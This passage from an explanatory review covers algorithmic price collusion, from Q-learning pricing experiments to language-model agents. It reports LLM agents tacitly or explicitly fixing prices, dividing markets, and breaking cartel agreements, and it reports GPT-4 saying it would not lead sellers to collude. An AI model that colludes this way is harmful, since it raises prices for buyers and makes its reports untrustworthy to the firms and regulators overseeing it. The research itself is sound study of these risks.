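| Demand varies at random, smaller swings | 0.80 |
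| Demand varies at random, larger swings | 0.70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

Part of the drop with more sellers comes from the learning method. Adding a third seller enlarges each program's table from 3,375 cells to about 50,000, and adding a fourth enlarges it to more than 750,000, while the amount of experimentation stays the same. When the researchers let three programs experiment more, the index rose to about 0.75. In older laboratory experiments, people often colluded tacitly in pairs, rarely in threes and almost never in fours, though some newer experiments have found more collusion in larger groups.

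The programs still coordinated when sellers had unequal costs, but on prices that favoured the less efficient seller. To maximise joint profit, that seller would have had to give up customers to the lower-cost one, and the programs had no way to compensate it.

Of the complications tested, random market entry and exit weakened collusion the most. Punishments became mild, and a price cut was profitable in a sizable share of cases. Real markets often combine several of these complications, but Calvano and colleagues tested them only separately.

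### Sellers who take turns

In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) had two Q-learning programs take turns setting prices, since two shops rarely change their prices at exactly the same moment. The programs sold identical goods, so the cheaper seller got every customer. Each program saw only its rival's current price and chose among seven prices between 0 and 1. A program could punish its rival for undercutting without remembering earlier rounds, because the rival's current price already showed whether it had undercut.

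In 667 of 1,000 runs, the programs earned more than the competitive profit, and neither could have done better by changing its strategy while the other kept its own. In 241 of those runs, they charged the monopoly price. Klein then forced one program in each of these 241 pairs to undercut the other. Prices spiralled downward, and the program that undercut lost money overall. After a few rounds, one program returned to the monopoly price and the other followed.

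With 25 prices to choose from, the programs mostly stopped settling on a steady price. They undercut each other in small steps until prices were low, then one of them jumped back to a high price and the decline began again. Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle and have often observed it at petrol stations. The same program always made the costly jump, while the other kept undercutting and earned more. Average profits stayed above the competitive level, but almost none of these runs were stable in the game-theoretic sense, because the program that kept resetting the price could have earned more with a different strategy. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* therefore offers good evidence of collusion when there are few prices, but with many prices it mainly shows that competition between these learners can fail in other ways.

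*Collusion and Artificial Intelligence* extends the model to sellers whose costs vary at random. When costs varied moderately, the programs still produced both steady prices and price cycles. When costs varied more, only price wars occurred, though the programs still earned more than competitive profits.

### Newer algorithms

Q-learning is slow because it stores its estimates in a table and updates one cell at a time, so learning that 1.70 is a good price doesn't change its estimate for 1.74. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, so what a program learns about one price also changes its estimates for similar prices. Many economists had assumed that if simple programs can learn to collude, more sophisticated ones would pose a greater risk.

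*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compared three algorithms in the same logit market with 15 prices and found that Q-learners earned higher profits than the two deep learning algorithms. Pairs of Q-learners reached a profit index of about 0.6. Pairs using deep Q-networks (DQN), the neural-network version of Q-learning, reached about 0.1, and pairs using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts a pricing strategy directly in small steps, stayed near 0. The gap was smaller in two markets with identical goods, where DQN reached about 0.3.

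Deng and colleagues suggest that Q-learners collude because they learn from each round as it happens. When prices have barely changed lately, each new round reinforces whatever high price the pair has reached. DQN instead learns from randomly chosen past rounds, which breaks up this sequence.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) reports that soft actor-critic, another deep-learning method, can learn to collude much faster than Q-learning. It trains one network to estimate how profitable each price is and another to choose prices. It can choose any price in a range, and it experiments more where its estimates are poor. Pairs of these programs reached an average profit index of about 0.3 in 50,000 rounds, with individual sessions between 0.1 and 0.6. When Frick forced one program to undercut for a single round, the cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of the tests.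 In those tests, the rival cut its price for one round, and then both prices climbed back.

These results are weaker evidence of collusion than those for Q-learning. Sellers who chose prices at random from the permitted range would have reached a profit index of about 0.4. The share of unprofitable cuts was already 41 percent after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive, and it didn't grow as prices rose. Frick also examined price paths only after unprofitable cuts, so we should expect to see some retaliation in them. However, the profitable cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent, so sellers had little reason to undercut. With three sellers the profit index fell to about 0.25, and with four the programs needed about 100,000 rounds to learn punishments that often deterred a cut.

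The two studies got very different results for PPO. In Frick's simulations, it reached a profit index above 0.8 within about 5,000 rounds, but it did so by charging high prices whatever its rival did. In Deng and colleagues' simulations, it set prices close to the competitive level. Both studies used the same logit demand, so how researchers set up an algorithm seems to matter at least as much as which algorithm they choose. Neither study supports a simple rule that more advanced learners collude more.

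### Does the learning take too long?

At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. That would be 97 years if sellers changed their prices every hour, or eight years if they changed them every five minutes. Frick's 50,000 rounds would take nearly six years with hourly pricing. The programs in the Calvano experiment began to raise their profits long before they settled, but the early gains were modest.

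*Artificial Collusion*, a paper in *Management Science*, concludes that Q-learning can learn to collude only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm's objective. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, profit 100 rounds away is worth less than 1 percent of the same profit now, so a firm that valued the future this way would not care what its program might earn after 850,000 rounds.

The same paper objects that the experiments make both sellers use the same algorithm, with the same settings and starting moment, even though an alternative pricing rule would earn more. It argues that this much synchronisation suggests the firms would need an explicit agreement. Deng and colleagues provide some support for this objection. They trained a pair of Q-learners for a million rounds, froze the strategy of one, and set it against a new DQN or PPO program. The new program learned to charge about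 1.6 while the Q-learner stayed near 1.8. The new program earned more than its share of the monopoly profit, while the Q-learner earned roughly the competitive profit. This result is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Calvano and colleagues that even a clever opponent could gain very little by exploiting their trained programs.

The usual reply to the objection that learning takes too long is that firms can train their programs in simulation first. Calvano and colleagues point out that the Go program AlphaGo trained in self-play for weeks before it faced professional players. One of their own training sessions took a few seconds of computing time. They add that some markets are much faster than retail, such as financial markets, where traders can interact millions of times within days or even hours. A model of such a market would have to treat supply and demand differently, though.

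Simulation lets pricing algorithms practice for many rounds, but not necessarily against the kind of rival they will face in a real market. Unlike a good Go move, which works against almost anyone, a high price is profitable only against a rival who will match it and respond to price cuts in a compatible way. Calvano and colleagues found that coordination learned with one partner carried over poorly to another at first, even when both used the same algorithm. Human rivals are even less predictable. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) found that outcomes varied greatly when people set prices against algorithms, because people used such different strategies.

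The reply is therefore strongest when competing firms use programs that trained together. Deng and colleagues note that many sellers on Amazon and eBay already buy their pricing software from outside suppliers. If a supplier trained two copies against each other and sold them to rival shops, the copies could start colluding on their first day, as long as the simulated market was close enough to the real one. Programs trained separately would still have to learn to coordinate in the real market, and their firms would lose profits while they learned.

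## Did those agents learn to punish cheating?

After Calvano and colleagues forced a price cut, a price war followed and then prices recovered. They took this as a sign that their programs had learned to punish cheating, as the members of a human cartel do. But prices can also stay high because neither program has noticed that it would earn more by undercutting. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call collusion genuine if punishment keeps the price high, and spurious if the sellers are only missing this opportunity to earn more.

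Genuine and spurious collusion call for different remedies. A ban on retaliatory pricing might stop genuine collusion, but it would do nothing about programs that learn badly, which need to experiment more or learn from better information. Spurious collusion should fade as agents improve, because better learners would notice that they could profit by undercutting. Genuine collusion could persist, since better learners would also see that retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable.

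### How prices can stay high without punishment

The simplest explanation is that the programs experimented too little. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin tested learning programs that remembered too little to threaten each other. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) summarises their work as showing that such programs reach high prices only if something limits their ability to explore. Two identical programs that never randomise can also get stuck at high prices, because they change their prices in the same way at the same time and neither tests what would happen if it alone undercut.

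John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found a related problem in programs that either had no memory of past prices or cared only about current profit. In theory, the only stable outcome for such programs was to sell at cost, but they settled well above it. The programs never experimented at random, and as Calvano and colleagues explain in their 2023 paper, each began by greatly overestimating how well every price would do. Each price it tried did worse than expected, so it lowered its estimate for that price and switched to one it still overrated.

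Suppose the goods are identical, cost 1 to make, and sell for up to 2. A program tries 1.50 several times while its rival is charging 1.40. It sells nothing, so it lowers its estimate of what 1.50 earns. Later both charge 1.80, split the customers, and earn 0.40 each. Charging 1.50 would now earn 0.50, but the program still has its low estimate from the earlier rounds, and nothing prompts it to try that price again. Programs make this mistake less often if they also calculate what the other prices would have earned and update every estimate in every round, but this requires some information about how the market works.

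*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) proves that Q-learners can get stuck at high prices permanently once they stop experimenting. If all their estimates start at zero, they may never learn that undercutting is profitable. The same process can trap them at the competitive price, depending on which prices they happened to try.

Learning errors can also become linked across agents. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied programs without memory in the prisoner's dilemma. With Hofstadter's payoffs, the cycle they describe would run roughly like this:

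1. Both programs cooperate and earn $3 a round, so each values cooperating at about $3.
2. One of them occasionally tries defecting and earns $5. Once its estimate for defecting rises above $3, it switches.
3. The other program now earns nothing by cooperating, so it soon switches too, and both earn $1.
4. Both defect in nearly every round, so their estimates for defecting fall quickly. They rarely try cooperating, so their estimates for cooperating stay high, and both go back to it.

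The programs cooperate most of the time, even though defecting has a higher payoff in every round. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. They prove that it can keep prices up in the type of market that Asker and colleagues simulated, and that it can lead advertisers' bidding programs to divide up the keywords in online auctions. The coupling disappears if a program updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed.

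Many real sellers use a simpler method and leave their rivals out of the calculation altogether. They fit a demand curve to their own past prices and sales, then charge whatever price the curve suggests is most profitable. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, show how this can go wrong. In a simple version of their model, two sellers have no costs, and the first seller's sales are

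$$q_1 = 12 - 2p_1 + p_2.$$

The competitive price is 4 and the monopoly price is 6. If the two prices have always moved together, the first seller would infer from its records that raising its price by 1 loses it only one sale. Raising its price alone would lose it two, but the rival's increase sends one customer back. The seller therefore fits the curve $q = 12 - p$, and the price that maximises $p(12-p)$ is 6.

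Baek and colleagues assume that each seller starts by trying random prices independently of the others. If the sellers happen to try similar prices on the same side of the competitive price, their later prices drift in the same direction, which creates the misleading correlation. When they all start from the same average price below the competitive price, prices eventually rise to the monopoly level. Simulations based on the rental market in Greater Boston also produced high prices.

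Wu and Zeevi (2026) find in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* that sellers who ignore their rivals still reach the competitive price if they never stop experimenting. If their experiments fade out too quickly, they can end up at any of a range of prices. A seller that tracks its rivals' prices earns more than those that don't, and if every seller does so, the market becomes competitive. High prices of this type therefore last only as long as sellers keep ignoring their rivals' prices.

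Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe a case in which both sellers optimise reasonably well. One uses a no-regret algorithm, which over many rounds earns at least about as much as the best single fixed price would have. The other draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution and never reacts to anything.

Suppose the goods are identical and cost nothing to make, and buyers will pay up to $10. The unresponsive seller charges $10 in half the rounds and $4.80 in the rest. The learner could charge $4.79 and sell in every round, or charge $9.99 and sell in half of them, which brings in an average of about $5 a round. It learns to charge $9.99. The unresponsive seller sells only when it charges $4.80, and buyers pay about $7.40 on average, although competition would push the price close to zero. If the unresponsive seller charged one fixed price instead, the learner would undercut it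 and take all its customers.

Neither seller threatens the other, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that in some pairs of this type, neither could gain by switching algorithms. They suggest widening the definition of algorithmic collusion to include such cases. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, disagrees, arguing that collusion requires at least two participants. The learner does what a good pricing program should do when demand is steady, and only the other seller distorts the price. Hartline accepts that the outcome isn't competitive, and warns that a regulator may struggle to tell a manipulative seller from a careless one.

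### Were the original programs just learning badly?

None of this proves that the programs in the 2020 experiment were stuck in such a trap. Calvano and colleagues tested this in their 2023 paper by comparing two ways of exploring in a market with identical goods, a cost of 1, a monopoly price of 2 and 15 available prices.

Programs without memory can't punish anyone, so any collusion between them must be spurious. These programs settled on prices well above cost when they started with inflated estimates, as in the work by Asker and colleagues. When they instead experimented at random, as in the 2020 experiment, they almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost.

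The researchers then gave the programs one round of memory and varied the discount factor, which is the weight given to future profit. Programs that started with inflated estimates kept prices high even when that weight was close to zero, so the prospect of later losses can't have been the reason. Programs that experimented at random competed when the weight was low and earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profits when it was high.

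These results are good evidence that memory and patience made a difference in the 2020 experiment, as they should if the collusion was genuine. Calvano and colleagues conclude that punishment produced the high prices in that experiment, but that Waltman and Kaymak's earlier results were spurious because Waltman and Kaymak's programs stopped experimenting too soon. The comparison doesn't show what strategies the programs learned, so Calvano and colleagues again relied on forced price cuts to study them.

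### What a forced price cut can prove

*Artificial Collusion* has a counterexample in which prices drop and recover even though the sellers' strategies are not in equilibrium. Two sellers, A and B, can each charge a high or a low price, and each follows a fixed rule based on the previous round:

- A charges the low price only if it charged the low price last time and B charged the high one.
- B charges the low price only if it charged the high price last time and A charged the low one.

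Both agents start at the high price, and we force A to cut its price for one round. Both charge the low price in the next round and return to the high price in the round after that. With a discount factor above about 0.27, A loses money overall. This looks like punishment followed by forgiveness, but A never responds when B cuts its price, so B could earn more by charging the low price in every round. The high price lasts only because B's rule doesn't do that.

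In 1,000 simulated runs with two prices, 41 percent of pairs learned a rule called win-stay, lose-shift. A seller following it charges the high price if both charged the same price last time and the low price otherwise, so cheating leads to one round of low prices before cooperation resumes. Another 2 percent learned permanent punishment, and 4 percent always competed. The remaining 53 percent learned rules that weren't in equilibrium. Yet both sellers charged the high price about three quarters of the time, so many of the high prices didn't depend on working punishment.

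The same figures also show that Q-learners can learn to punish. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* likewise found that its most successful programs used win-stay, lose-shift. But both studies used much simpler settings than the original experiment, where 15 prices allowed far too many possible strategies to list and check.

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, raised a different doubt. They observed that price wars also followed when one program increased its price, though a cartel has little reason to punish a member for charging too much. Calvano and colleagues replied that this is still genuine collusion, since even the textbook strategy of permanent punishment reacts to any departure from the agreed price. But they admitted that the response to price increases puzzled them.

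### An audit of 1,024 pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, followed up on these doubts in the original market, which had 15 possible prices. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners for two million rounds each, then switched off learning so that every program followed a fixed table. The collusion index, computed from prices, averaged 0.67, which corresponds to a price of about 1.78.

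They first repeated the forced price cut. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and both programs returned to their earlier prices or price cycle in 1,006. The cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. The published pattern is therefore real, and the dispute is about its cause.

Next, they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival cut its price, to about 1.51 on average, and then prices recovered as before. This agrees with Epivent and Lambin's finding. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a punishment strategy may react to any departure, so they don't treat this result as decisive on its own.

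They then traced where the programs' strategies lead from each of the 225 possible situations, which they could do because, with learning off, last round's two prices fully determine the next two. In 914 pairs, every situation led back to the same price or cycle. Prices in these pairs would recover after any disturbance, whether or not anyone had cheated. Calvano and colleagues had similarly found in 2020 that 92 percent of sessions returned from every situation, but they took this as a sign that the programs could restart cooperation.

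To see how much of this comes from the setup, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the agents' tables with random numbers instead of training them. These untrained pairs returned to their earlier prices in 70 percent of trials, compared with 99 percent for trained pairs. Training also made the return faster, in about 5 rounds instead of 14, and more likely to end at a high price. So recovery alone is weak evidence of a learned strategy, although such a fast and reliable recovery clearly comes from training.

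Another test put each program against a scripted rival that would charge a high price until the program undercut it, and then compete forever. Within four rounds, 77 percent of the programs undercut this rival and set off a permanent price war. An agent that understood the threat would have kept the price up. The researchers built two punishment strategies by hand and fitted them into the same tables the programs used, so the programs could have stored one.

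The most important test of deterrence is how much a program could gain from the best possible deviation. A forced cut lasts one round, after which the program returns to its usual strategy, but a real cheater could plan further ahead. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable plan against each partner's fixed table, accounting for all of the partner's reactions. This plan raised a program's total discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Both programs were already doing as well as they could in only one pair.

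This seems to contradict the 2020 paper, which reported that in about half of the sessions neither program could do better against its partner, and that the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think both results can be right. They read the earlier method as checking whether a program would gain by changing one move and then returning to its usual strategy, while their calculation also covers plans that keep deviating.

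The researchers attribute the missed profit to how the programs learn. As random experiments become rarer, a pair of programs keeps returning to the same few situations, and the rest of each table remains almost untested. Adding more prices creates more situations to test. When the researchers increased the number of prices from 15 to 50 but kept the training time fixed, the price index fell from 0.64 to 0.33. But Calvano and colleagues, who let training continue until strategies settled, still got a profit index of 0.70 with 100 prices.

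How much the 17.5 percent gain matters depends on whether a realistic rival could find the profitable plan. The calculation assumes perfect knowledge of the partner's table, which no competitor would have. However, Deng and colleagues trained programs against a frozen Q-learner, and those programs did learn to undercut it profitably. The gain also depends on training time, falling to an average of 10.4 percent when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs until their strategies were stable, as in the original experiment.

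The audit suggests that these programs deter one-round price cuts but not a cheater that plans ahead. This is weaker deterrence than the theory of repeated games requires of punishment, but stronger than in the traps described earlier, where nothing deters undercutting. The audit covers only one type of learner in one market, so deep-learning programs and language models need separate tests.

### Partners and strangers

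A program that has learned a general strategy for colluding should be able to use it with a new partner. Calvano and colleagues tested this in 2020 by matching programs from different sessions and letting them keep learning, but without random experiments. The profit index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

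In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) switched learning off and tested whether the programs' learned strategies worked with new partners. During training, the profit index was between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the sellers' costs. With new partners, the programs earned only competitive profits on average, and playing longer did not raise them. Eschenbaum and colleagues describe this as overfitting, which means that a learner fits the details of its training so closely that it fails elsewhere.

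Lopes de Moraes and De Losso got a similar result in their larger population. Over 2,000 random matchings, the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, so the average price dropped from about 1.78 to 1.53. Even programs whose original pairs had settled on the same price couldn't sustain it when matched with each other, because they had different ways of returning to it after a disturbance.

Collusion can survive a change of partner if the programs are simpler. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let each program see only its own last price, the results with strangers were almost identical to those with the original partner, and in some markets prices stayed high. With less information, the programs couldn't adapt to one partner's particular behavior or respond directly to a rival's price cut. But *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that programs can learn "self-punishment",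 a reward-and-punishment scheme that doesn't depend on the rival's actions. Eschenbaum and colleagues therefore worry less about programs colluding once they meet in the market than about firms coordinating beforehand on how to design them.

Customers in the audited market pay about 20 percent more than the competitive price, whether the programs punish cheating or just never learn that cheating is profitable. But the reason for the high price affects what would bring it down. Replacing one of the programs breaks up the collusion at once if the programs have stopped learning. If they are still learning, the 2020 experiment suggests that they will rebuild it, though only after tens of thousands of rounds.

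### Traders that do both

Punishment and poor learning can both sustain collusion in the same kind of market. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated AI traders with private information about an asset's value. According to The Decoder's *AI trading bots can independently learn to coordinate for higher profits*, the traders learn by reinforcement in a market with passive investors and a market maker who sets the price. Heavy trading moves the price, which reveals the traders' private information. The informed traders would therefore earn more as a group if each traded less, but any one of them could earn more by trading more while the others hold back.

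The traders learned to hold back without communicating, and they earned profits above the competitive level. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored information about the asset, the traders used price-trigger strategies, like the firms in Green and Porter's model. Under those conditions, an unusual price movement was a fairly reliable sign that someone had traded too heavily, and the others responded by trading aggressively themselves.

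In other conditions, such as when random trading made prices noisy, Dou and colleagues attribute the collusion to "over-pruning", in which a learner discards a strategy too readily after bad results. A trader that tries aggressive trading and loses money may give it up for good and never find out that the loss was bad luck. If an aggressive strategy does well by luck, the trader keeps trying it, and later results tend to correct the overestimate. The traders therefore end up too cautious, which benefits them all.

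Noise makes cheating harder to detect, so in theory it should weaken collusion. In these simulations, it weakened the threat of retaliation but also made the traders worse at learning, and their profits stayed high. A rule against retaliation would therefore miss much of the collusion in noisy markets, where the traders would have to learn better before they competed.

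## Do language-model agents collude without talking?

A Q-learner needs hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to keep its price high. A language-model agent, which is a large language model that acts repeatedly in an environment, can start at once because it has already learned from a vast amount of text. A seller can ask it in plain English to maximise profit. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested what happens when two rival sellers do this.

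### GPT-4 sets the prices

The market was the same as in the Q-learning experiments, with a competitive price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925. Each seller had its own agent based on GPT-4, and a run lasted 300 rounds. In each round, an agent received its cost, both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, and its own sales and profits. It also received the notes it had written in the previous round, because the model otherwise retains nothing between calls. It then explained its reasoning, rewrote its notes and set a price.

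The instructions made long-run profit the "TOP PRIORITY". They didn't describe the demand curve, reveal that the rival was also a program, or mention collusion, retaliation or price wars. The agents could not send each other messages.

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of these instructions. Both told the agent to explore many pricing strategies. The cautious version warned against "actions which undermine profitability", while the aggressive version allowed risky experiments and included the reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold."

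Both versions led to supracompetitive prices in 21 runs each. With the aggressive version, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, and the collusion index, computed from profits, was about 0.55. With the cautious version, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. The cautious agents already had the information in the reminder that low prices sell more. When the researchers asked them whether this was true, they said yes 20 times out of 20.

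A seller choosing between these two texts would hardly think of the choice as a decision about collusion. Asking the model wouldn't help either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it wouldn't.

Prices stayed above the competitive level when demand varied at random, when one product was better than the other, and when the two sellers used different versions of the instructions. In that last case, the aggressive agent charged less than the cautious one and earned more. The researchers also told aggressive agents that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. In theory, impatience makes collusion harder, but the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. The agents became 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars in their notes, perhaps because the new sentence drew their attention to the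 future.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, by contrast, patience mattered a great deal. Patient agents settled on high prices, short-sighted agents priced competitively, and the results in between followed the discount factor that the researchers specified. A vague preference for early profit may be too weak an instruction to have this effect.

Other details of the set-up matter too. *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* reports that two language-model sellers kept prices above the competitive level without being told to, but that the outcome depended on whether the simulation ran in English or Portuguese. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that agents built like those of Fish and colleagues kept prices high even when the cheapest seller takes the whole market, where standard pricing algorithms tend toward the competitive price. It also found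 that the outcome depends on how sellers deploy their agents, so an auditor who examines only the model and the prompt could miss the cause of a high price.

Wording also mattered when Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally. Competition should push both bids up to the full value and leave no profit. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments each kept an average profit of 11.5 percent of the item's value, compared with 0.6 percent for agents told that higher bids win more often.

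### Notes about price wars

The agents' notes may help explain why prices stayed high. Of the 88,419 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Cautious agents wrote about 60 percent of them.

A model's written reasoning may not be what drives its choices, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the agents' written plans affected their prices. They reset a finished run to an early round, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence such as "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war", erased its other notes, and let it choose again. Across 3,024 trials, prices were 0.039 higher than in the original runs. Sentences about undercutting, implanted in the same way, lowered prices by 0.038. The researchers erased the notes in both cases, so erasure alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite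 directions. The sentences therefore influence prices, though each effect is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

This shows that an agent told to worry about a price war charges a little more, but not that its rival would start one. To check for this, Fish and colleagues looked at how each agent's price followed its rival's price in the previous round. When the rival's price was 1.00 higher, a cautious agent's next price was about 0.10 higher, and an aggressive agent's about 0.02 higher. They describe this as consistent with reward and punishment, but it is weak evidence of either because prices can move together for many reasons.

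### Dividing the market

Sellers can also avoid competing by each leaving part of the market to the other. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, gave two firms the choice of how much to produce of two products. The price of each product was

$$p = 100 - \frac{Q}{2},$$

where $Q$ is the total quantity that both firms put on sale. In the main version, the first firm could make product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, while the second firm's costs were the other way round.

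If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both prices are about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it can sell 60 units at 70 and earn 1,800. But a firm could earn another 200 in a single round by also making 20 units of the other product. The formula for repeated games implies that the threat of a permanent return to competition deters this if the discount factor is at least 0.36.

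The agents, which again kept notes but couldn't communicate, played 50 rounds without knowing when the game would end. In an example run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only seller of one product. Buyers' surplus, the difference between what the goods were worth to them and what they paid, fell to 73 percent of its competitive level. Full monopoly would have reduced it to about 67 percent. Lin and colleagues tested six models, each playing against itself, and found that many could divide the markets but only a few restricted output enough to hurt buyers.

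They infer that the agents understood that re-entering a market would provoke retaliation, because firms that had left did not come back. But they never made a firm re-enter to see what its rival would do, and an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet did consider returning to a market it had left, noting that its rival's lower output had made this profitable. The prompt also suggested that making little or none of a product might be justified, "especially when marginal costs are high", which is close to telling the firms to specialise. The better evidence for tacit collusion is that GPT-4.1 also divided the markets when the two costs were 49 and 50. With costs that close, a firm gains almost nothing from specialising unless the other firm does the same.

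### What changes when the agents can talk

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and were each told to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches.

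The researchers then removed all direct communication channels, but the agents could still see a public board of listings and used it to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, and links it to the tendency of agents built on the same model to behave alike. But sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices if they competed fiercely, so matching prices are a sign of tacit collusion only if they stay well above cost.

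In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, each agent runs a vending machine at the same location as its rivals and can negotiate with them openly. Futurism reports that in one test Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel, the price of bottled water rose to $3, and the model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

A later test had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 compete for a simulated year. They could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Over the test, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one.

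This is explicit collusion, and so are the cases in *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, where models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to set price floors. Talking makes it easier to settle on a price, but the agents in the Arena, like the booksellers, still had trouble holding one another to it, even after agreeing by email.

### Four sellers, four models

So far, the silent agents have mostly faced copies of themselves, but competing shops may well use different models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put four sellers in a version of the same logit market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The agents ran on the cheapest current models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. They received a shortened form of the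 cautious instructions and could not communicate. Lee ran each of eleven combinations of models 20 times, for 200 rounds per run.

| Sellers | Collusion index (profits) | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
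| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 of 20 |
| Two DeepSeek, two GPT | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 of 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

In 14 of the 20 runs with four GPT sellers, prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that many customers stopped buying, which hurt both customers and sellers. The sellers' low index therefore doesn't mean they competed.

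Claude and Gemini sellers ended up with high, steady prices. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stopped moving. But in four runs, the Gemini sellers settled at their opening price of 3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, they called this a stable cooperative equilibrium.

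Mixing models made no significant difference on average. Adding Gemini sellers to a market of Claude or DeepSeek sellers tended to raise profits, because prices both started and settled higher, while mixed markets with Claude but no Gemini did worse than the same models did in single-model markets. No difference for a particular mixture is statistically reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons, except perhaps the low index in the market with one seller of each model. *Institutional AI* (2026) had already repeated the market-division game of Lin and colleagues, and by Lee's account it found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

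Apart from the erratic GPT sellers, the sellers that raised the price gained the least from it. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. By charging six cents less, DeepSeek achieved a profit index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In markets with one seller of each model, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek. Lee compares this to price leadership among human firms, where one firm sets a high price and smaller ones profit by charging slightly less.

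A leader could try to stop this by cutting its own price in response. After round 30, Gemini sellers lowered their price after only 22 percent of new undercuts, and Claude sellers after 18 percent. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the other three stayed at the monopoly price would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. The high prices seem to have lasted mainly because the sellers stopped looking for more profitable ones, as happens in the spurious collusion of some Q-learners.

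### Forcing an agent to cheat

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for enforcement directly. Calvano and colleagues had done so by forcing a Q-learner to undercut its rival. Language models are harder to test this way because their answers are partly random, so a price that falls after a forced cut might have fallen anyway. Tran and Yu therefore compared two copies of the same market:

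1. They stop a running market and copy everything in it, including the agents' notes and the random numbers that will shape their later answers.
2. In one copy, they force an agent to cut its price for a single round. They leave the other copy alone.
3. They let both copies run on and compare the rival's prices, and the profits of the agent that cheated.

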